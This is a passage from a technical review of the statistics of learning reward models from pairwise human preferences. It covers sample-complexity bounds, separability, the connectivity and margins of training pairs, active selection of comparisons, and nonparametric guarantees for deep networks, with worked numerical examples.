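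A developer can fit this probability directly or, as OpenAI did, split each ranking into pairs. Splitting treats the pairs as independent, so in this example it multiplies 0.731, 0.881 and 0.731 to get 0.47. But the pairs aren't independent, because if A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C. Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods converge to the true readout and that fitting the whole ranking is more efficient in the long run. In their simulations with three features, four or nine responses per ranking and up to 500 rankings, fitting the whole ranking gave the smaller error, and the gap was wider with nine responses.

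Their finite-sample bounds put the two methods in the opposite order. The bound for whole rankings has an extra factor of K⁴ and uses γ = e^(−4LB). For K = 4, LB = 1 and 4,096 features, the quantity divided by n is about 3.1 billion for whole rankings and 372,000 for the split data. They attribute the reversal to a loose analysis of whole rankings, the better method.

In both bounds, n is the number of rankings, not the number of pairs they yield. With one ranking per prompt, n would be about 33,000 for InstructGPT.

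### Sharper results for logistic regression

The lemma is loose partly because its proof combines the lowest possible curvature with the highest possible noise, and no single pair has both. On any pair, the curvature and the variance of the residual both equal p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. If 99% of annotators agree, the outcome is nearly certain and both are about 0.01.

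Classical statistics uses this match. If d stays fixed while n grows, the average excess loss of the fitted readout approaches d/(2n) nats per comparison, whatever the true readout is. The same theory bounds the squared error in score differences by d/(γn) instead of d/(γ²n). At LB = 5, this reduces the 93 million in the table to about 616,000.

Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, showed when a result of this kind holds for finite n. They measure signal strength by b, which here is the standard deviation of the true score differences. If the feature differences are Gaussian, the excess loss is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n once n exceeds a constant times b(d + log(1/δ)), with b replaced by e ≈ 2.7 if it is smaller. This removes the exponential factor, and the number of comparisons needed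 grows only in proportion to b.

This improvement depends on the shape of the feature distribution. Chardon and colleagues note that if we assume only that the features have thin tails, an exponential dependence on the signal strength is unavoidable. Pairs with a large true difference contain little information, because every readout close to θ* predicts the same winner. The information comes from near-ties, so there must be enough of them, and their feature differences must vary in every direction other than that of θ*.

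Suppose preferences depend on a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether the response refuses the request, and the two responses in every pair differ in it. Every true score difference is then b or −b, so there are no near-ties, and the curvature on every pair is close to e^(−b) when b is large. If the same signal is spread evenly over thousands of yes-or-no features, the score differences are nearly Gaussian and the favourable result holds again, for signals up to about √d.

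When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, θ* can be defined as the best-fitting readout. For well-behaved features, the bound then keeps its form, apart from an extra factor of b on the log(1/δ) term and some logarithmic factors. Chardon and colleagues proved that the extra factor of b is necessary.

Even these results don't explain how a readout can learn from 10,000 comparisons. With 4,096 features, the estimated excess loss from fitting the weights, d/(2n), is 0.20 nats per comparison. If b is 1.3, meaning that annotators choose the truly better response about 71% of the time, then perfect knowledge of the true reward would lower the loss by only 0.14 nats relative to a coin flip, which is less than the estimated excess. With 200,000 comparisons, the excess falls to 0.01 nats.

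### Fewer directions than features

The bounds would shrink if d counted only the directions that matter for comparing responses. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved a bound of this kind in *Pointwise or Pairwise* for a related problem, in which each response comes with a noisy numerical reward and the model fits differences between rewards by least squares. The main term of their bound replaces d with the number of independent directions in which responses to the same prompt differ, which excludes features that describe only the prompt, such as its language or topic.

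This saving is probably small for real hidden states, because a direction counts in full even if responses barely vary along it. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) writes a preference vector as a combination of all 4,096 eigenvectors of the embedding covariance for Llama-3.1-8B.

The lemma's proof uses d in place of an exact quantity, the sum of s/(s + λ) over the eigenvalues s of Σ, which measure how much the pairs vary along each direction. A direction counts as nearly one if s is well above λ and as nearly zero if s is well below it. Suppose the total variance is 1, with 90% shared equally by 100 directions and the rest shared equally by the other 3,996. With λ = 0.0005, the sum is about 285, compared with d = 4,096. The drawback is the λB² term, which reflects a bias towards zero in the directions that contribute little to the sum.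 Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful text usually lie near a low-dimensional surface, but they do not measure the eigenvalues.

Lee and colleagues also show that fitting differences can do worse than regression on the raw rewards when responses to the same prompt rarely differ in true quality, because few pairs then contain any signal. They tested both approaches on frozen features from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 3,072 features per response, 800 training prompts and rewards from three existing reward models. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, fitting differences gave significantly lower regret when choosing among responses to new prompts. At 512 responses per prompt, regret was 10% to 24% lower.

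The advantage became clear only after more than 50,000 scored responses, and a numerical score contains more information than a binary choice. Lee and colleagues leave the Bradley–Terry case to future work.

### When a readout can fit every comparison

All the bounds so far concern a finite estimate, which may not exist without the limit B. A set of comparisons is separable if some readout scores every recorded winner above its recorded loser. Each time we double that readout, every score difference doubles and the loss falls, so no finite readout has the lowest loss.

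Cover's theorem, from 1965, gives the chance that a readout over d features can fit every label on n pairs when the labels are coin flips. If any d of the feature differences are linearly independent, this equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 coin tosses, which is exactly one half at n = 2d. With 4,096 features, the chance drops sharply from about 98% at 8,000 pairs to about 1% at 8,400, and is practically zero at 10,000.

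Real labels are easier to separate than random ones, because most of them agree with a single direction. Candès and Sur worked out the threshold in 2020 for Gaussian features and Bradley–Terry labels, in the limit where d and n grow in proportion. Evaluating their formula for 4,096 features gives these approximate figures:

| Standard deviation of true score differences | Choices that agree with the true reward | Data are separable up to about |
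|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8,200 comparisons |
| 1 | 67% | 9,300 comparisons |
| 1.3 | 71% | 10,000 comparisons |
| 3 | 84% | 15,000 comparisons |

If annotators choose the truly better response more than about 71% of the time, some readout other than the true one will probably fit all 10,000 comparisons. Near that threshold, the true readout disagrees with about 2,900 of the recorded choices, and the readout that fits every comparison reproduces all of those mistakes. Chardon and colleagues proved a version for finite samples. They also describe how a strong signal and many dimensions together make the data separable, usually along a direction other than θ*.

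The figures in the table are only a guide, because hidden states are not Gaussian and Chardon and colleagues expect the exact threshold to depend on the distribution of the features. By these figures, an experiment with about two and a half comparisons per weight, such as the one by Pukdee and colleagues, is close to the threshold.

Zhu and colleagues limit the readout's norm to B, which keeps their estimate finite. On separable data, the fitted readout generally reaches this limit, so the size of its scores reflects the analyst's choice of B rather than the comparisons.

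### Which readout gradient descent finds

Without such a limit, gradient descent keeps increasing the weights, but Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that on separable data their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction. The margin here is the smallest fitted score difference in the training set for a readout of norm 1, not the true reward difference.

If three pairs have winner-minus-loser feature differences of (1, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1), the first training step from zero, with step size 1 and the summed loss, gives weights of (2, 0.5). The first weight grows more because two pairs increase it, one of them three times as much as the other. The pair (3, 0) then has a score difference of 6 and almost no effect on later steps. After 100 steps the weights are about (4.7, 4.6), close to the maximum-margin direction, which weights the two features equally. In the long run, only the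 pairs with the smallest score differences determine the direction.

The norm of the weights grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. After a million steps, each weight in the example would be only about 14. In practice, the scale of the rewards therefore depends on when training stops and on any penalty on large weights. Training usually makes a single pass through the data and stops long before the limit.

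This makes the predicted probabilities unreliable but matters less for ranking, which depends only on the direction of the readout. Chardon and colleagues bound the errors in direction and norm separately when a finite estimate exists. When the signal strength b is large, the error in direction is of order √(d/(bn)) and the error in norm is of order √(b³d/n). A stronger signal therefore improves ranking but makes the size of reward differences harder to estimate.

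A simple estimator shows how much easier it is to find the direction. It averages the winner-minus-loser feature differences, which gives the direction of the first gradient descent step from zero. If the features are Gaussian, uncorrelated and of equal variance, and b = 1.3, the average has a component of 0.49 along the true direction and noise of total size √(d/n) in the others, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. With 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons, the noise is 0.64, so the estimate is about 53 degrees from the true readout. Two readouts at that angle order a random pair the same way 1 − 53/180 = 71% of the time.

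| Comparisons | Angle to the true readout | New pairs in the true order |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53° | 71% |
| 33,000 | 36° | 80% |
| 200,000 | 16° | 91% |

This calculation does not require a small effective dimension or any special structure in the features. It partly explains the ranking accuracy of 74% to 82% that Pukdee and colleagues reached with a frozen backbone. The comparison is loose, because their features were not Gaussian and a stronger reward model supplied the test labels. The calculation also assumes that the true reward is linear in the backbone's features, which only pretraining could have made true.

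### When the features are slightly wrong

Fixed features may only approximate the ones that determine people's choices. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) analysed one such case in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*. Their learner interacts with a user whose goals and beliefs it cannot observe. It uses an imperfect model to estimate the probabilities of these hidden states from the interaction history, then computes features from the estimates. The annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the correct features, but the learner fits its readout to the inaccurate ones.

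They extend Zhu and colleagues' argument to this case and get a bound with three terms:

- a statistical error of order √d/(ρ√N), where N is the number of comparisons and ρ is a curvature constant like γ;
- an error from the inaccurate features, which grows with ε, the average error in the estimated probabilities;
- a bias from the regularisation that keeps the covariance matrix invertible.

Only the statistical error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. With Zolnouri and Cayci's choice of regularisation, the other two errors are together of order √ε, so halving them requires cutting ε to a quarter. Once the number of comparisons is on the order of 1/ε, collecting more improves the bound only a little. They present this as an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the actual error levels off in the same way.

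The theorem does not cover fine-tuning, because it assumes that the errors in the features are small and fixed before the preference labels are used. When developers train the backbone on comparisons, the same labels that determine the readout also change φ, so the errors in the readout and the features are no longer independent.

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues took a step towards that case by letting the reward be any smooth function of the parameters. Besides limits on the reward and its gradient, they assume a limit α₂ on how fast the gradient changes with the parameters. For a linear readout the gradient is φ itself, so α₂ is zero and the result reduces to the original lemma. Otherwise the bound has an extra term that remains however much data there is. If the limits on the reward, the gradient and the parameter norm are all 1 and α₂ is 0.1, the bound never falls below about 1, while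 true score differences are at most 2.

With unlimited data, the true parameters still minimise the loss in this setting, so the term may come from the proof method rather than the problem itself. Zhu and colleagues left open how to remove it.

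## Which pairs are compared and how far apart they are

Zhu and colleagues' lemma bounds the error on pairs like those in the training set, but a reward model has to rank new pairs. Pukdee and colleagues proved a bound on ranking accuracy on new pairs for any bounded class of reward functions, including neural networks. The bound depends on the margins of the new pairs and on how well the training pairs cover them, and both affect how many comparisons a developer needs.

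### Errors smaller than the margin

If response A is truly better than B by 0.8 and the reward model predicts a difference of 0.3, the error is 0.5 but the order is right. If the true difference is 0.2 and the model predicts −0.3, the error is again 0.5 but the order is wrong. An error smaller than the margin (the size of the true difference) can't reverse a pair, because it is too small to move the prediction past zero. A larger error doesn't always reverse the pair. For example, a prediction of 0.7 for the second pair is also off by 0.5 but has the right sign. Ranking accuracy is therefore at least the share of test pairs whose error is smaller than their margin.

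The same reward model can have high accuracy on one test set and mediocre accuracy on another if the margins differ. If its errors in reward differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it orders 96% of pairs correctly. If the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, it orders 80% correctly.

### Connectivity

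The comparison loss limits errors on the training pairs only. Pukdee and colleagues measure how far this limit carries over to test pairs with a number they call connectivity. Take two reward functions f and g from the class H that the developer is fitting, and write Δf for f(x, y) − f(x, y′). Connectivity is the smallest value, over all choices of f and g, of the ratio

λ = (average of (Δf − Δg)² over training pairs) / (variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts).

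If the two responses in each test pair are drawn independently, the denominator is half the average squared disagreement between f and g on test pairs. A small λ means two functions in the class nearly agree on the training pairs but disagree widely on the test pairs, so it is hard to tell them apart from the training data.

For a list of m items with one free score each, λ has a simple form. Draw a graph in which each item is a node and the weight of each edge is the share of comparisons between those two items. The graph's Laplacian matrix has each node's total weight on the diagonal and minus the edge weights elsewhere. If the test distribution is uniform over the items, λ equals m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of this matrix. For 100 items, four ways of spending the same number of comparisons give very different values:

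| Which items annotators compare | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| Every pair, equally often | 2.02 |
| One fixed item against each of the others | 1.01 |
| Each item only with its neighbours in a chain | 0.001 |
| Only pairs within two separate groups | 0 |

In a chain of 100 items where each is compared only with its neighbours, the estimated difference between the first and last items is the sum of 99 estimated differences, so errors accumulate. If the items form two groups with no comparisons between them, the comparisons give no information about how one group's scores relate to the other's.

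For a linear readout, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ Σ_Q^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training pairs' feature differences and Σ_Q is the covariance matrix of the test responses' features, centred for each prompt. If the features are uncorrelated, λ is the smallest ratio of training variance to test variance for any feature. Suppose a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the response is a refusal, differs in one of 10,000 training pairs, while half of the test responses to each prompt are refusals. The ratio for that feature is 0.0001/0.25 = 0.0004, so λ is at most 0.0004, however well the pairs cover the other features.

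Enlarging the class of reward functions cannot raise λ, because the minimum is then taken over more choices of f and g. If connectivity is poor for a linear readout, it is no better for a network that can represent every such readout.

### The accuracy bound

If all scores lie between −B and B and the class contains the true reward, the average squared error in test reward differences is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

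(1/λ) × (1/c) × ( R + M √(log(2/δ)/n) ).

Here c is the lowest curvature of the loss, sigmoid(2B)(1 − sigmoid(2B)), M = log(1 + e^(2B)) is the largest possible loss on a pair, and R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well score differences from the class can fit random labels on the n training pairs. The proof uses R to bound the excess loss. It then uses the curvature to convert this into a bound on squared error on training pairs, and connectivity to extend that bound to test pairs.

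For a linear readout with limited norm, R shrinks like 1/√n regardless of the number of features. However, the squared error also falls only as 1/√n, so halving the typical error takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times in Zhu and colleagues' lemma. The constants in the proof are also large. For features and readout of norm at most 1, a connectivity of 2 and 10,000 comparisons, they give a bound on the squared error of about 25 at 95% confidence, while predicting zero for every pair would give a squared error of at most 4. Reducing the bound to 0.25 would take about 100 million comparisons.

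Pukdee and colleagues then combine this bound with the margin argument. If C is the expression above without the factor 1/λ, and D is a constant, then

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D·C/(k²λ)

for every positive k, so we can choose the k that gives the best guarantee. The first term gives up on every pair with a margin below k. The second bounds the share of pairs with an error of k or more, using Markov's inequality, which says that at most a fraction s/k² of pairs can have an error that large if the average squared error is s.

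With margins spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an average squared error of 0.01, the best choice is k = 0.27, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 1 − 0.27 − 0.14 = 59%. Quadrupling the connectivity reduces the error bound to 0.0025 and raises the guarantee to 74%. Doubling every margin at the same error raises the guarantee by the same amount, but it also widens the range of scores and so lowers c. Actual accuracy can be much higher than the guarantee, as in the earlier example, where normally distributed errors of this size gave 96%.

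### Tests on sixteen items

To test the two terms separately, Pukdee and colleagues reused the 16 items, each a vector of 128 random numbers, and the small networks from their projection experiment. They measured accuracy over all pairs against the known reward.

The margin test replaced each prompt's true rewards with evenly spaced values in the same order, so neighbouring responses always differed by 0.125. When data were scarce, networks trained on comparisons generated from the evenly spaced rewards ranked pairs substantially better than networks trained on comparisons from the original rewards. The advantage shrank as comparisons accumulated, and it was largest on the pairs that originally had the smallest margins. Wider gaps help here because they tolerate larger errors and make the simulated choices less noisy. Widening a gap from 0.01 to 0.125 raises the better response's chance of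 winning from 50.2% to 53.1%.

The connectivity test kept the reward r* fixed and sampled losing responses with probability proportional to e^(αr*), for different values of α. Negative values of α favour low-reward losers ("easy negatives") and positive values favour high-reward ones ("hard negatives").

| α | −16 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 0.03 | 0.96 | 3.33 | 3.97 | 3.28 | 2.06 | 0.49 | 0.006 |

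The peak at −0.5 follows from the design. For r* to remain the target, winners must be drawn with probability proportional to e^((α+1)r*). At α = −0.5, the distributions of winners and losers mirror each other and together cover the whole range of quality. At α = −16 both come from the worst responses, and at α = 16 both come from the best. An "easy negative" in this experiment is therefore a bad answer paired with another bad one, whereas developers usually use the term for a bad answer paired with a good one.

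Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the worst-case definition of λ. A low λ shows that some functions in the class are hard to learn, but the true reward may not be one of them. That would explain good accuracy despite low connectivity, but they found poor accuracy despite high connectivity. The bound suggests a simpler explanation, that small margins or too few comparisons can reduce accuracy even when coverage is good.

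The connectivity values are estimates. The researchers trained f and g by gradient descent to minimise the ratio, so the estimate is too high if training stops short of the minimum. Repeated runs differed by about 10% or less for α between −4 and 4, but by 96% at α = −16.

Finally, they multiplied the true reward by a factor β and searched for the distribution of losers that maximised connectivity. The search raised connectivity at every β, but accuracy improved only when β was large. When β is small, the choices are too noisy for higher connectivity to help. At β = 0.1, the scaled rewards of any two responses differed by at most 0.2, so the better response would win at most 55% of the time. Developers could not run this search on real data, because it requires knowing the true reward.

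### Four preference data sets

Pukdee and colleagues also measured margins and connectivity in their frozen-backbone experiment, which used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 10,000 comparisons from each of four data sets. They took the test pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following comparisons, relabelled them with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and averaged the results over five runs.

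| Training data | Average fitted margin | Connectivity to the test pairs (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety and cover the general test pairs poorly. They gave the lowest accuracy despite large margins. SHP had the best coverage but the smallest margins, and gave the second-highest accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs training data with both good coverage and large margins.

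The pattern fits the theory, but four data sets can't establish it. Even among these four, accuracy does not always rise with connectivity. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy, though that difference is within the noise. The data sets also differ in their prompts, annotators and label quality, any of which could affect accuracy. Because a reward model supplied the test labels, the last column measures agreement with that model rather than with people. The model's name indicates a Llama-3.1-8B backbone, so its judgements may be unusually easy to reproduce from Llama features.

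The margin column is also a poor proxy for the theory's margin, which is the true reward difference. If the figures are raw reward differences, a margin of 10 would mean that 99.995% of human annotators agree, which is implausible. Because these data are close to separable, the size of the fitted scores depends heavily on how long training runs.

In this experiment, the researchers divided by the average squared disagreement on the test pairs, so the connectivity λ is exactly 1 when the training and test pairs have the same distribution. UltraFeedback's λ against its own test set was only 0.0009. Relabelling cannot be the cause, because swapping winner and loser leaves the covariance unchanged. Sampling error lowers the smallest eigenvalue, but for Gaussian features and a known test covariance, 10,000 pairs would still give a λ of about 0.13. The measured values are therefore safer for comparing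 data sets than for putting into the bound.

### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

A developer can generate many responses cheaply and pay only for the comparisons that would improve the readout most. In the bound on a readout's error for a new pair, the factor √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) does not depend on labels, so the developer can control it before collecting any, by choosing which pairs to compare. Choosing them is a problem in optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with allocating a limited number of measurements.

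Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, choose how often to label each candidate pair so as to minimise the largest value of zᵀΣ⁻¹z among the candidates. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, this minimum is d, the number of features, and it can be reached with at most d(d+1)/2 distinct pairs.

Suppose that 9,999 of 10,000 candidate pairs differ only in one feature, by one unit, and the remaining pair differs only in another. Labelling every pair once gives an error factor of 1 for the common feature and 100 for the rare one. The optimal design assigns half of the labels to each feature, so many annotators label the same rare pair, and the error factor is 1.41 for both features.

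After labelling, their method fits the readout and picks the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Scheid and colleagues, who ran no experiments, proved that the most true reward this method loses on any prompt in the pool is of order d/√T for d features and T comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in the worst case. The constants in the two bounds are far apart, at 30 in the upper bound and about 0.0017 in the lower. With 4,096 features, the theorem requires at least 17 million comparisons, and the upper bound falls to 1, half the largest possible loss, only at about 300 billion.

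They also showed that the developer has to see the whole pool before selecting from it. If prompts arrive one at a time, every pair before the last might differ only in one feature, while the best answer to the last prompt depends entirely on another. No selection method can then guarantee that the loss shrinks.

### Which comparisons carry the most information

The design above ignores how noisy each choice is. A comparison in which the better response wins with probability p contributes p(1 − p) z zᵀ to the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. With a single feature of weight 1, a pair whose rewards differ by 0.5 contributes 0.06, a difference of 2.4 contributes 0.44, and a difference of 6 contributes 0.09. The contribution is largest when about 92% of annotators prefer the better response. Very unequal pairs contribute little, as the results on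 logistic regression showed, and so do near-identical responses, because the feature barely differs between them.

Shen et al. (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling* (earlier titled *Reviving The Classics*), apply this criterion to a reward model's final linear layer and recommend pairs that cover the feature space and have moderate reward differences. Their selection method outperformed alternatives on several open-source language models and data sets. Letting annotators compare answers to different prompts improved efficiency further. These comparisons can also show how scores on one prompt relate to scores on another, which comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot.

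A developer who cares only about ranking can stop labelling a pair once its order is clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, apply this idea by dividing each pair's uncertainty by its margin when choosing comparisons. In their example, there are d pairs, each testing one feature, and all the true differences are 1 except for one of ε. A method that tries to reduce the largest uncertainty labels all pairs about equally often and needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons, while one that concentrates on undecided pairs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

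Their practical algorithm labels the pair whose confidence width minus estimated margin is largest. They tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons with a linear readout over frozen Gemma 2 embeddings, adding 50 labels at a time. It gave higher held-out accuracy than random selection and four other methods. Selection by coverage alone (D-optimal design) did well early and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with predicted differences closest to zero, started slowly but nearly caught up. Each pair in the data set has one fixed label, whereas the theory allows repeated labels for the same pair.

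The method also spends labels on distinctions that may not matter. Ordering a pair with a margin of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons, and getting it wrong costs 0.01 in reward. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, instead weight each direction by its effect on the final policy. For policies trained with DPO, they proved upper and lower bounds on the shortfall from the best policy, both proportional to

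trace(I Σ⁻¹) / n,

where I measures how sensitive the policy is to each parameter. If two uncorrelated parameters have sensitivities of 9 and 1, the best design gives the first one three times as many comparisons, since the shares go with the square roots. The trace is then 16, against 20 for an equal split. The true I and Σ depend on the unknown optimal policy, so they compute both from the starting model.

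In their simulations, drawing pairs according to the starting model's own probabilities did badly, and more labels hardly helped. That rule resembles the usual practice of sampling two responses from the model. *PILAF* (Feng et al., 2025) addresses the same weakness by changing how the model samples responses for labelling.

Han and colleagues also tested their design on language models, comparing it with an arbitrary selection of pairs. With GPT-2-large and 175 comparisons about film reviews, the design gave higher reward for the same departure from the starting model. With Pythia-2.8B, they selected 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's data, and GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting models' answers more often at all three sampling temperatures. These tests don't show an advantage over other designs.

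These methods describe a network by its features or gradients at one point in training. Liu and colleagues caution that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep reward models. If training the backbone changes φ, pairs that covered the original features well may not cover the new ones well.

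## Deep networks with unrestricted features

Pukdee and colleagues' accuracy bound covers neural networks, but it assumes that the fitted class contains the true reward. The nonparametric approach instead assumes only that the true reward is smooth, so that similar inputs have similar rewards, and lets a deep network learn whatever features it needs from the comparisons. A network of fixed size may never match the true reward exactly, so theorists study how fast the error shrinks as the number of comparisons and the size of the network grow.

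Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result of this kind. In their setting, a prompt is a point in the d-dimensional cube [0, 1]^d, and every prompt has the same finite set of possible responses. The reward of each response varies smoothly with the prompt, as measured by the Hölder smoothness β, which is roughly the number of derivatives that stay within a fixed limit. With β = 1, the reward cannot change faster than a fixed rate, and with β = 2 the same is true of its slope. They fit a ReLU network, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, by maximising the probability of the recorded choices. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry model and several others, such as the Thurstone model, which uses the normal cumulative distribution function in place of the sigmoid.

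### How dimension slows learning

A rough calculation shows why d matters so much. Suppose we divide the cube into cells of side h and estimate the reward separately in each. Within a cell, a simple polynomial matches a β-smooth function with a squared error of order h^(2β), which shrinks with h. But the N comparisons are split among h^(−d) cells, so each cell gets about N·h^d of them, and noise adds a squared error of order 1/(N·h^d). Setting the two errors equal gives a total of order N^(−2β/(2β+d)). A classical result in statistics is that no method can achieve a faster rate for every β-smooth function.

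Luo and colleagues proved that a deep network's squared error, averaged over prompts and summed over responses, falls at least as fast as N^(−β/(d+2β)), ignoring logarithms. The exponent is half the best possible one, because their proof bounds the gap between training loss and true loss for all networks at once, including very poor ones. With β = 2, the rates imply these increases in data:

| Input dimension d | Data needed to halve the squared error at the best possible rate | Data needed to halve Luo and colleagues' bound |
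|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 times | 128 times |
| 20 | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 4,096 | 2^1025 times | 2^2050 times |

The last row applies to a network that takes the final hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B as input, and 2^2050 has 618 digits. A better proof would not help much, because even the best possible rate requires 2^1025 times the data. These factors describe how slowly the error falls, not how large it is at the start, but they still mean that smoothness alone cannot explain how a reward model learns useful preferences from 10,000 comparisons. Either real rewards are much simpler than a typical smooth function of 4,096 variables, or the pretrained features already capture most of what determines the reward.

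Greater smoothness does not make the bound useful. If β were as large as d, halving the bound would take only eight times the data, but the bound also contains the factor d^(β+1), which has about 14,800 digits when d = β = 4,096.

### Choosing the size of the network

The proof splits the excess loss of the fitted network into two parts. The approximation error is the excess loss of the best network in the class. The sampling error arises because the training pairs are a random sample, and it grows with the network because a larger class can fit more of the noise. Both depend on M, which is proportional to width times depth up to logarithms. In the bound, the approximation error falls as M^(−2β/d) and the sampling error grows as M/√N.

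With d = 10, β = 2 and N = 16,384, and with all constants set to 1, the two parts are:

| M | Approximation error | Sampling error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 256 | 0.11 | 2.00 | 2.11 |

Luo and colleagues choose the size at which the two errors are of the same order, here M = 32. As N increases, they increase only the depth, because the number of weights grows linearly with depth but with the square of the width.

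The constants are large, however. For this example, the theorem prescribes a network about a million units wide and 48,384 layers deep. The bound on the squared error contains the factor 81·d³·(log N)², which alone brings the bound to about 1.9 million with 16,384 comparisons. If rewards lie between −2 and 2 and there are two responses, a model that scores every response zero has a squared error of at most 8. The bound falls below 8 only with around 10^58 comparisons.

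That figure does not include the conversion from excess loss to squared error, which divides by the lowest curvature of the loss and by a measure of coverage, as in the bounds of the previous sections. If true reward differences reach 5, dividing by the curvature alone multiplies the bound by 150. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) avoids this exponential factor by measuring ranking errors instead, on the grounds that comparisons may determine only an order, not meaningful numbers.

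### From squared error to regret

A policy needs only to pick the best response, which is easy when annotators clearly prefer it. Luo and colleagues express this as a margin condition. For any other response, the share of prompts on which annotators prefer the best response to it with probability at most 1/2 + t must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and larger values mean clearer preferences. For example, if the probability of choosing the best response is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across prompts, it is below 60% on a fifth of them. The share below 1/2 + t is proportional to t, so α = 1/2.

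Under the margin condition, the regret of a greedy policy is at most a constant times the squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). Without the condition, the exponent is 1/3. The proof splits prompts by whether the best response leads by more than a threshold, much as Pukdee and colleagues' accuracy bound splits pairs, and limits large errors in the same way. The new step deals with prompts where the lead is below the threshold. A mistake there adds little regret, and the margin condition limits how many such prompts there are. The result does not depend on how the reward was estimated, so it also applies to a linear readout.

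The exponent 1/3 is unnecessarily low. On any prompt, a greedy policy loses at most the error in the best response's score plus the error in the chosen response's score. Its average loss is therefore at most about the root-mean-square error, which gives an exponent of 1/2 with no condition at all. Similarly, a result that Audibert and Tsybakov proved for classification in 2007 gives 1/(2 − α) in this notation. The difference in data is large for d = 10 and β = 2:

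| α | Data needed to halve the regret bound, exponent 1/(3 − 2α) | Data needed, exponent 1/(2 − α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | 2^21, about 2.1 million times | 16,384 times |
| 0.5 | 16,384 times | 1,450 times |
| 0.75 | 1,450 times | 430 times |
| close to 1 | 128 times | 128 times |

Clear preferences therefore help, but the smoothness assumption limits how clear they can be. Suppose prompts fill the whole cube and the best response differs between regions. The reward difference must then pass through zero between those regions. If β is at least 1, the share of prompts within t of a tie is at least proportional to t, so α cannot exceed 1/2. At α = 1/2 the theorem only matches the simple argument above. A larger α requires gaps between prompts, for example between clusters of questions that each have one obviously correct answer. Real prompts may well have such gaps, but none of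 the work discussed here estimates α for a preference data set.

### Experiments in ten dimensions

Luo and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with ten inputs (d = 10) and two possible responses. The reward of the first response was 2 sin(4u), where u is a weighted sum of the sines of the inputs, and the reward of the second was the negative of that. They trained networks on 16,384 comparisons, with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13, and repeated each configuration 50 times.

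Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, as the trade-off between the two errors predicts. Many sizes gave nearly the lowest regret, so a developer would not need to know β to choose a good one. The pattern was the same under the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models and for two other reward functions.

In a second experiment, they fixed the depth at 4 and the width at 64 and made some comparisons ambiguous. They replaced the true choice probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6 for 10% to 80% of the training and evaluation pairs, in steps of ten points, then measured regret on clean data. Regret and the differences between runs both increased with the share of ambiguous pairs.

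These experiments support the qualitative picture but do not test the rates, because neither the number of comparisons N nor the dimension d varied. The true reward depends on the ten inputs only through the single number u, which makes it much easier to learn than a typical smooth function of ten variables. All the networks were also far smaller than the one the theorem prescribes.

The second experiment varies the quality of the labels. It does not vary the margin either, because the true rewards, and so the gaps between the best response and the other, stay the same. A choice made with a random probability between 0.4 and 0.6 is on average a coin flip, so at the highest level only about 3,300 of the 16,384 labels contain any information about the reward. Luo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs, which could well help if those labels are mostly noise.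 But filtering the training data does not make the best response to a new prompt any clearer, and the logistic regression results showed that pairs that are ambiguous because the responses are nearly equal are informative for fitting a readout.

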